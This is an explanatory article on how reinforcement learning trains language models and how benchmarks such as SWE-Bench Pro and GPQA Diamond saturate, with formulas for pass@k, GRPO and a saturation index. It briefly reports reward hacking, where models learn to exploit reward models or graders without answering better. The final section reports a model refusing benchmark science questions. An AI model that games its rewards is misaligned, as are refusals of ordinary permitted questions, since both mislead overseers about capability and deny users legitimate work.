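# Benchmark saturation in language models trained by reinforcement learning, and what it implies for forecasts of capability

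## What is a benchmark, and how does reinforcement learning train a language model?

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether AI models can fix and extend real software. When Deng, Da and colleagues introduced it in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the best model solved 23.3% of its public tasks. Eight months later the best pass rate was 80.3%, according to OpenAI's audit *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In the same audit, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken.

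A test like this is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A benchmark is called saturated once the best models all score near its ceiling, and it then loses most of its use for comparing them. SWE-Bench Pro was a replacement for an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, on which models had passed 70%. Deng and colleagues expected the older benchmark to give developers less and less useful feedback over the following six to twelve months. The models are large language models, which generate text (including computer code) one fragment at a time. Their training changed in late 2024, when reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers began to spread. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, and each update makes the successful attempts more likely.

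### The parts of a benchmark

Each problem in SWE-Bench Pro has a task description, a set of tests and a working environment. One problem concerns Open Library, the Internet Archive's project to make a web page for every published book. Its import tool takes data about books from Amazon and ISBNdb, and the task is to add Google Books as a fallback for when those sources have nothing useful. The model receives the task description, a list of requirements that people wrote to remove ambiguity, and the names of any functions that the tests use. It has to return a patch, which is a file of changes to the code. The environment is a packaged copy of the codebase with everything it needs to run, so every model starts from the same state.

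Each patch is graded by running tests. Some tests fail on the original code and must pass once the patch is applied. Others already pass and must still pass afterward, which catches a patch that adds the feature but breaks something else. A program or procedure that checks whether an answer is right is called a verifier. In mathematics, a verifier can be much simpler than a test suite, because it only extracts the final number and compares it with the known answer. Verifiers can make mistakes. Deng and colleagues ran each set of tests three times and discarded those with inconsistent results, but they concede that a correct patch can still fail if it solves the problem in a way the tests were not written to accept.

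The score is usually the share of tasks solved. Researchers often compare it with a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) used experts with PhDs, recruited by the company, as the baseline for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used the average score of human entrants as the baseline for the AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. A model "above the human baseline" has therefore beaten trained scientists on GPQA Diamond but a typical contestant on the AIME. OpenAI added that its model's result on GPQA did not make it more capable than a PhD in all respects.

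Benchmark designers also have to decide which tasks to publish. Anyone can inspect and run a public task, but its text and solution may end up in the training data of later models, a problem called contamination. SWE-Bench Pro therefore divides its 1,865 problems into three sets. It publishes 731 and withholds 858 similar ones from other codebases, to check later whether models have become suspiciously good at the public ones. The remaining 276 come from startups' private code, and for these it publishes only scores. GPT-5 scored 23.3% on the public set and 14.9% on the commercial set, while Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8% and so moved ahead of GPT-5. These drops may not be due to contamination, since the paper suggests that the commercial codebases are more complex.

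A language model on its own only produces text. To work on a codebase, it needs a harness, also called a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop for taking actions. The harness shows the model a file, receives a command, runs it, returns the output and repeats. For SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues used a harness called SWE-Agent, with a limit of 200 turns per task. They also tried Agentless, which scored low because it had trouble editing several files at once, and the average reference solution changes 4.1 files. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and when the best score rises, either may have improved.

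### One attempt or several

Models choose their words with some randomness, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The usual headline figure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The more general pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k .$$

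*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of a task on which 50 of 200 attempts pass. The task's pass@1 is 0.25 and its pass@10 is about 0.94, because the probability of ten failures in a row is about 0.06.

With few attempts to go on, putting the measured pass rate into this formula gives too low a figure on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the correction that researchers now use. Given n attempts of which c are correct, it asks how often a random selection of k of them would contain no correct one:

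$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. The simple formula would give 0.44.

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, so the average pass@10 can't be calculated from the average pass@1. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 50%. A model that solves every task half of the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%.

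### The stages of training

According to *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025), all the laboratories trained their models in roughly the same three stages at the start of 2025. The first is pretraining. The model processes an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before. Pretraining gives the model general knowledge and fluent language but does not make it reliable at following requests.

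In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained to imitate good answers to a smaller collection of prompts. Good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is often no single correct one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

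The method in that survey's title, RLHF for short, makes use of such comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better. In one of the survey's examples the prompt asks for the name of the South African president. One model answers Jacob Zuma; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the annotator prefers the second answer. From many such choices developers train a reward model, a separate model that assigns any answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). The standard assumption is that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

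$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_w) - r(x,\,y_l))}} .$$

If two answers have equal rewards, people are predicted to prefer each half the time, and if the rewards differ by 2, they are predicted to prefer the higher-reward answer about 88% of the time. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with higher rewards and penalizes it for moving too far from where it started. Because the reward model only estimates what people like, enough training for higher rewards will cause the language model to drift towards answers that exploit errors in that estimate, and the penalty is there to limit this.

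Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name, though others had already used the idea for mathematics. Its verifier gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, says that RLVR uses a program as the judge, where preference training uses a learned one.

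The first results were modest. Lambert and colleagues trained on just under 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program could check. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. The researchers also found that the verifier's score alone worked better than combining it with a reward model's score.

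### One step of RLVR

Many developers do this training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeek-Math model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company later used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

A step begins with a question, to which the model writes a group of answers, sixteen in DeepSeek's case. The verifier checks each answer and gives it a reward, in the simplest version 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward with the average of the group:

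$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)} .$$

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward of answer i, G is the number of answers, std is the standard deviation of their rewards, and A<sub>i</sub> is the advantage of answer i. Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all sixteen get the same reward, the question contributes nothing to the update. Finally, the algorithm changes the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

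The algorithm limits how far a single update can go. Write ρ<sub>i</sub> for the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. GRPO maximises the group average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) .$$

Because of the clipping, the model gains nothing by making a good answer more than 1 + ε times as probable in one update. The last term penalizes the model for differing from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the strength of the penalty. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network to estimate the model's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the computation the second network would require, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains.

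For R1-Zero, the verifier compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known results and ran the model's programs on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that put their reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek didn't use a reward model for these tasks because it had seen models learn to score well without answering better, which researchers call reward hacking. Each step covered 32 questions with 16 answers each, so the run of 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million graded answers, far more than people could have graded at a reasonable cost.

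### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1, the model that started the wave of reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. With one attempt per problem, it averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. A majority vote among 64 answers per problem raised o1's score to 83%. OpenAI reported that the model kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on each problem, but it described the training only in general terms.

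In January 2025 DeepSeek published a recipe for training a language model by reinforcement learning. The cleaner of its two experiments, R1-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and that a vote among 16 answers scored 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average of the human contestants. The answers also grew longer as training continued, with more checking and more changes of approach. Some of the gain came abruptly around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, so the improvement depended on the longer limit as well as the rewards. R1-Zero's answers were unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore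 brought back supervised fine-tuning and used reward models for general requests, while keeping verifiers for mathematics, code and logic.

Willison (2025) wrote that by the end of 2025, reasoning of this kind had become a signature feature of models from nearly every other major laboratory. Karpathy described RLVR as a major new stage of training, added to the existing three.

### Benchmarks and training environments

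Training in this way uses up tasks, and an industry now supplies them. It makes RL environments, each of which combines a task, a starting state and a grader so that a model can practise the task. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around this industry for the research group Epoch AI. Their examples include a copy of Airbnb's website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates, and a code repository with a failing test suite, where the grader reruns the tests after the model has changed the code.

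The repository example has the same parts as a problem in SWE-Bench Pro. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2025), Will Brown defines an environment as a harness together with tasks and rewards, and lists evaluation and reinforcement learning among its uses. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that customers request environments for training perhaps ten to twenty times as often as environments for testing. Deng and colleagues mention earlier work by Da and colleagues that used repository problems of this type for training. *Tülu 3* took its mathematics prompts from the training portions of GSM8K and MATH, and reported its gains on the same two benchmarks.

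Karpathy calls benchmarks "almost by construction" verifiable environments. An evaluator averages the grades into a score, while a training run converts them into advantages and uses those to update the model.

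## When is a benchmark saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer helps compare the best models, but researchers use at least four rules to decide when this has happened. Some call a benchmark saturated when models reach a fixed score, often 80%, and others when models match human performance. A stricter rule requires models to reach the highest score possible given the errors in the benchmark. Other researchers ignore the level of the scores and check only whether the top results are so close that chance could explain the differences. These rules can give different answers, so a count of saturated benchmarks is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

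### Four definitions

In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported on 52 benchmarks, and called a benchmark saturated if any model had reached 80% accuracy. By that rule, 27 were saturated and 25 were not. Of the 25, fifteen came out in 2025, eight in 2024, and two, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, before 2024. Deveci and Ataman conclude that models had passed nearly all benchmarks released before 2025. This is too strong, because ten of those benchmarks were still below 80% and at most 27 had reached it, so at least 27% were unsaturated.

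A fixed score is easy to apply because it takes only one number per benchmark, but 80% means different things on different tests. Random guessing scores 50% on a test with two options per question, so a model at 80% has covered 60% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. With four options, it has covered 73%. The rule also depends on companies continuing to publish results, and Deveci and Ataman noticed that companies tend to drop a benchmark once their models do well on it. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), neither GPT-5.6 nor Claude Opus 5 had a reported score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, or on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Saturation is a likely reason, but a company may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or because the result doesn't suit its marketing.

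Comparing models with a human baseline ties saturation to a standard outside the benchmark, but it is difficult to decide which humans to use. The baseline is PhD holders for GPQA Diamond and average contestants for the AIME. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rejects human baselines as a criterion. Many benchmarks have no human baseline, or have one that was measured inconsistently. A benchmark may also still distinguish between models that have all overtaken people.

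The noise ceiling is the highest score a correct solver could expect, given that some tasks are broken or wrongly graded. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, point out that mislabelled test examples may put 100% out of reach of even the best hypothetical model. *TamilEOT* (2026) contains a worked estimate. Its benchmark tests whether a model can tell from a clip of a Tamil telephone call that the speaker has finished a turn. Each label rests on two sources of evidence, which agree on 62.3% of the test clips. A human listener's check of a sample put label accuracy at 99.3% for those clips and at 93.5% for the disputed 37.7%. The ceiling is the weighted average:

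$$0.623 \times 99.3\% + 0.377 \times 93.5\% \approx 97.1\% .$$

A model that scored much higher than about 97% would be reproducing the labellers' mistakes. The best model scores 86.13%, which is above an 80% threshold but about 11 points below that ceiling. The ceiling is a rough estimate because it comes from one person listening to 197 clips, and three of that person's verdicts turned out to be wrong.

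The highest score a model can reach on a benchmark may be higher than 100% minus the share of broken tasks, because models sometimes pass broken tasks. By OpenAI's count, about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, but the best model passed 80.3% of all the tasks, so it must have passed some of the broken ones.

Akhtar and colleagues base their definition on whether a benchmark still separates the top models. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly take the evidence of saturation to be that scores have bunched together among a particular group of models, tested at a stated time and in a stated way. They hold that no raw score can serve as a universal criterion. Applying this definition requires knowing the uncertainty in each score, which benchmark papers seldom give. Ulurmak and Kurban cite Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used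 uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

### GPQA Diamond under the four definitions

GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, shows how far these definitions can differ. The reference site labindex lists scores of 65% for PhD-level experts, 34% for skilled non-experts with internet access and 25% for random guessing. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the ceiling is about 95%, because some 5–10% of the questions are invalid.

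Akhtar and colleagues reproduce a 2025 leaderboard on which Grok 4 was first with 87.7%, GPT-5 second with 85.4% and GLM 4.6 fifth with 82.9%. All five models had passed 80%, and Grok 4 was more than 22 points above the experts. The benchmark was therefore saturated by the fixed-score and human-baseline criteria, but not by the noise-ceiling criterion, since the ceiling was still about seven points above the best score.

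The gap between first and fifth place was 4.8 points, or nine to ten questions. On a test of 198 questions, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3.6 points, so the gap would need to exceed about 7 points to be significant at the 95% level. The benchmark therefore could not reliably separate the top five models, and was saturated by this definition too.

Someone who had stopped using GPQA Diamond at that point would have missed further progress. On 1 September 2026 the top three models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The gap between first and third place was about one and a half questions, and the benchmark was now saturated by all four definitions. (If as many as a tenth of the questions are invalid, the leading models must be giving some of the same wrong answers as the answer key.) Vals AI no longer runs the test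 on new models, and Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* describes GPQA as "clearly saturated".

### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues set two conditions for saturation, to cover cases like GPQA Diamond in 2025. The top models' scores must be statistically alike and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are alike but far below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. This may happen because current models share a weakness, or because the test is noisy or too coarse to register real differences, and better models or better testing can end it. In slides on the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as an example of a test on which models clustered well below the ceiling. GPQA Diamond was somewhere between saturation and stagnation in 2025, when top scores were seven points below its ceiling.

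Ott and colleagues distinguished three reasons why the best score on a benchmark may stop rising: the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest, or the benchmark has reached its ceiling. They gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public repository. Only about half of these had results from three or more dates. For 654 benchmarks with a longer record, they used a clustering algorithm to group 1,079 curves of the best score over time, one for each metric, by shape. Of these curves, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 flattened early, and 241 stayed nearly flat and then jumped.

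More than a fifth of the curves belonged to a group in which a long plateau ended in a burst of progress. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark has reached its ceiling, and the 378 curves that flattened early may include both saturated and stagnated benchmarks, since shape alone can't distinguish them. The data end in mid-2021, before the current kind of language model. Ott and colleagues also estimated that the repository held only about a third of the record-setting results, so some of the apparent plateaus may reflect missing papers.

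### The saturation index

Ott and colleagues described plateaus without setting a numerical test for saturation. Akhtar and colleagues supply one, an index between 0 and 1 that anyone can calculate from a leaderboard. It takes the scores of the top five models, written as fractions with s<sub>1</sub> the highest and s<sub>5</sub> the fifth, and the number of items in the test, n. The first step is to estimate the uncertainty in a score s:

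$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}, \quad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

With α = 1, this is the usual standard error for the share of correct answers among n independent right-or-wrong items. The default, α = 0.5, replaces the number of items with its square root, so a test of 500 items counts as if it had about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose this default because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With α = 1, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever appear saturated.

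The next step combines the uncertainty in the first and fifth scores, and divides the gap between them by the result:

$$SE_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_{\Delta}} .$$

R is the normalised range, the gap measured in standard errors. The index is then

$$S = e^{-R^2} .$$

If the five scores are identical, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the uncertainty, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues label S very low below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high at 0.9 or above. They use five models because most of the leaderboards have results for only about five to seven recent, capable ones.

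On a hypothetical benchmark with 500 items, the best model scores 80.9% and the fifth-best scores 79.0%. The values of s(1 − s) for these two scores add up to 0.320. With α = 0.5, dividing this sum by √500, or about 22.4, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.120, or 12 percentage points. The gap of 1.9 points is only 0.16 standard errors (R = 0.16), so S is about 0.98, a "very high" level of saturation. With α = 1, the divisor is 500 and the standard error falls to 2.5 points. R rises to 0.75 and S falls to about 0.57, a "moderate" level for the same scores.

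### What the index depends on

Real benchmarks can move even further. Akhtar and colleagues publish the figures behind five of their results. Setting α = 1 in the formula and using those same figures gives the last column here.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
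| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

MATH-500 is the oddest case because its index is low with α = 1 even though the benchmark is saturated in any ordinary sense. Its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Scores near 100% have little sampling error, so a gap of five questions out of 500 lowers the index considerably.

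That doesn't make α = 1 the right choice, because the index compares the best of five scores with the worst, and luck alone will spread five scores out. If five equally able models each answered a separate random sample of questions, the gap between first and fifth would average about 1.65 standard errors. With α = 1, an R of that size gives an S of about 0.07, so a perfect tie would typically be labelled "low". Real models answer the same questions, so their luck is partly shared and the gap between equally able models is smaller, but the formula doesn't account for this.

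The labels also fit poorly with the paper's other test, which treats two scores as statistically alike if they differ by no more than 1.96 standard errors. An R of 1.96 corresponds to an S of only 0.02, so by this test the top five models are statistically alike on nearly every benchmark in the "low" bin. One of these benchmarks is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Its R is 1.23, but Akhtar and colleagues describe its top models as substantially separated.

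Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their settings matter. The order of the benchmarks was fairly stable, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between settings, but the labels often changed. With three models instead of five, 48.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same bin. Changing α from 0.5 to 0 left 23.3% in the same bin, and changing it to 1 left 18.3%. Akhtar and colleagues say that most of the moves were between neighbouring bins, though three of the five benchmarks in the table move further. The index is therefore more trustworthy for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

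Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation requires scores close to the ceiling, but they rarely have an independent estimate of the ceiling, so they use the best observed score instead. The best model then meets this condition by definition. LiveBench's top score was only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves call this stagnation. Yet its index is 0.99, higher than that of MATH-500, where models had almost nothing left to gain.

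The same ambiguity affects later uses of the index. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied it to benchmarks of code, mathematics, question answering and writing. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores. Of seven writing benchmarks, all but one had a high index, although most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar takes this as a sign of a limit that no model can exceed, because a prompt for a story doesn't contain enough information to fix what a good story is. Formally, the limit is

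$$\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target output Y before anyone sees the prompt X, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. For arithmetic the ratio is 1. For creative writing it is lower, since the best answer also depends on the reader's taste.

The limit may well exist, but the index can't confirm it, because S is the same whether models are stuck at a permanent limit or a temporary one. Applying the formula to ratings of stories can also inflate the index. The term s(1 − s) is the variance of right-or-wrong answers, but for graded marks between 0 and 1 it is the largest variance possible, so it can overstate the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores from judges need their own estimates of uncertainty.

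Models that tie under one scoring rule may be separable under another. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) considers only items that models already answer correctly, and has a judge compare the transcripts in pairs. These comparisons predict the models' capability better than a baseline does, so the transcripts still provide some information when the pass rate no longer does. The advantage over the baseline shrinks when the items are limited to those that more of the models solve. It shrinks most in science, where transcripts are often short, and least in agentic tasks, where two models can reach the same result in very different ways.

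### A study of sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues built the index to find out which kinds of benchmark saturate. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 model cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text and had a reasonably current leaderboard. They found two more candidates in highly cited papers, then looked for benchmarks of types that were still scarce, such as multilingual ones. The final set has 60 benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, size, answer format and the way people had written or collected its items.

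With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. The 29 include both saturated and stagnated benchmarks, because the index can't distinguish them. The 60 are also benchmarks that large developers like to report, which may differ from benchmarks in general.

The study tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate faster.

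| Expected to saturate faster | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public test sets | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Synthetic or hybrid, as opposed to human-written | By method of curation | Expert-curated were less saturated at similar ages; fully synthetic also low, but recent |
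| Closed-ended answers, such as multiple choice | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used | All 60 | Older were somewhat more saturated; citations had no significant effect after adjusting for age |
| Built from templates | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's age and test size are the main predictors of saturation. They also conclude that expert curation helps a benchmark last, but that private test sets and open-ended answers do not. The evidence is considerably stronger for some of these conclusions than for others.

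The result on private test sets is the weakest, because only four of the benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% standard on a simple count. Four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60, of which 29 were saturated, would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Akhtar and colleagues say they reject the hypothesis, and Akhtar and Reuel list private test sets among the safeguards with no protective effect. But with four cases, the study could hardly have detected a protective effect if there was one. Hiding the answers may still limit contamination, which is a separate matter from whether the top scores converge.

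The comparison of answer formats uses two groups of similar size and age, so it is better evidence that open-ended questions alone don't keep a benchmark useful. It doesn't rule out a modest benefit from such questions.

Age has a smaller effect than the conclusions suggest. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest, and the trend was not statistically significant. The main evidence for an effect of age is a Bayesian regression on all the properties together, in which age and test size had the most consistent associations with the index. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation, but a close fit is easier to obtain with nine kinds of predictor and only 60 benchmarks.

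Even if the association between age and saturation is real, its cause is uncertain. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually compress the scores by optimising repeatedly against a fixed target, but they acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. A simpler explanation is that older benchmarks have been used to test more generations of improving models.

The formula for the index includes test size. If the invented benchmark above had 50,000 items instead of 500 and the scores stayed the same, its index would drop from 0.98 to 0.78. The formula therefore creates some association between large tests and low saturation, and the regression result partly reflects this. Writing longer tests is still good advice because they measure small differences more precisely, but that reason is statistical and doesn't depend on the study.

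Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated but also older, and ages differed significantly between curation methods (p = 0.0017). Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated at comparable ages, but experts also tend to write harder questions, so difficulty may explain the difference. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as expert-curated benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated for a long time, though such examples can date quickly. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of ARC-AGI, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

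All six hypotheses are about how fast benchmarks saturate, but the index describes a leaderboard at one moment. A benchmark that saturated within a year of its release and one that took six years can have the same S today. Measuring that speed requires each benchmark's release date and the date the best models reached its ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues leave the analysis of leaderboards over time to future work.

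## How long have benchmarks lasted?

A benchmark's lifetime is the time between its release and the day the best model passes a chosen threshold. GLUE, a collection of nine tests of language understanding, came out in April 2018 and lasted 14 months. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games, came out in March 2026 and lasted a little over five months, at least under the more generous of two testing methods. Some benchmarks released between the two lasted more than three years.

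The table lists fifteen well-known benchmarks in order of release. Where there is a usable human baseline, the threshold is that score. Otherwise it is a round number, usually 90%. It is 80% for the two SWE-bench versions, because they contain broken tasks, and 85% for the first two versions of ARC-AGI, because the organisers required that score for their main prize.

| Benchmark | Released | Best early score | Human baseline | Threshold passed | Lifetime (months) | Latest top score |
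|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Apr 2018 | about 70 | 87.1 | June 2019 | 14 | – |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | about 71 | 89.8 | Jan 2021 | 20 | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | about 20% (2020) | – | Dec 2024 | 61 | 98.5% (Nov 2026) |
| MMLU | Sept 2020 | 43.9% | 89.8% (estimate for specialists) | Dec 2023 | 39 | – |
| MATH | Mar 2021 | 6.9% | 90% (one olympiad gold medallist) | Sept 2024 | 42 | 99.2% (MATH-500, 2025) |
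| HumanEval | July 2021 | 28.8% | – | May 2024 | 34 | – |
| GSM8K | Oct 2021 | about 55% | – | Mar 2023 | 17 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 39% | 65–70% | Sept 2024 | 10 | 96.0% (Sept 2026) |
| OSWorld | Apr 2024 | 12.2% | 72.4% | by June 2026 | at most 26 | 85.0% (revised version, June 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33.2% | – | Nov 2025 | 15 | – |
| FrontierMath | Nov 2024 | under 2% | – | by Sept 2026 | at most 22 | 97.6% (Tier 4, Sept 2026) |
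| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | under 10% | – | not yet | 22+ | 74.2% (with tools, Nov 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | 3% (May 2025) | – | by July 2026 | at most 16 | 95.8% (Nov 2026) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Sept 2025 | 23.3% | – | June 2026 | 8–9 | 80.3% (June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | 0.5% | 100% (by definition) | Sept 2026 | 5 | 100% (Nov 2026) |

XLNet, a model from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, outscored people on GLUE, and Microsoft's DeBERTa outscored them on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor. Gemini Ultra passed the estimated score of specialists on MMLU by sampling 32 answers per question. GPT-4 passed 90% on GSM8K, and GPT-4o passed 90% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The reasoning model o1 saturated both MATH and GPQA Diamond. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified. Republic World's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Challenges GPT 5.5 and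 Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 80% on SWE-Bench Pro.

The date given for OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate an ordinary desktop computer, is only the latest possible one. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review* reproduces June 2026 scores from Anthropic in which four models were above the human baseline, from Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.2% to Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%. Those scores are for a corrected version of the test. OSWorld 2.0 and then OSWorld 2.1 have since appeared, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, has also changed. Its hardest section, Tier 4, came out in mid-2025 and now has a second version.

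Most of the dashes in the last column are there because developers have lost interest in those benchmarks. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results on about forty tests, none of which is GLUE, SuperGLUE, MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval or either SWE-bench version.

The lifetimes depend heavily on the thresholds. GPQA Diamond lasted 10 months if the threshold is the experts' score, but 24 months if it is 90%, which no model passed until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The MATH paper also reports a score of 40% for a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics. If that score is the threshold, MATH lasted 15 months instead of 42.

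### GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA Diamond is already saturated by all four definitions, and OpenAI's September table lists six models scoring between 92.6% and 96.0%. Differences in willingness to answer now affect scores more than differences in ability. When Vals AI tested Claude Fable 5, it sent the questions the model refused to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the combined score was 93.18%. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports a score of 55.56% when refusals are counted as failures.

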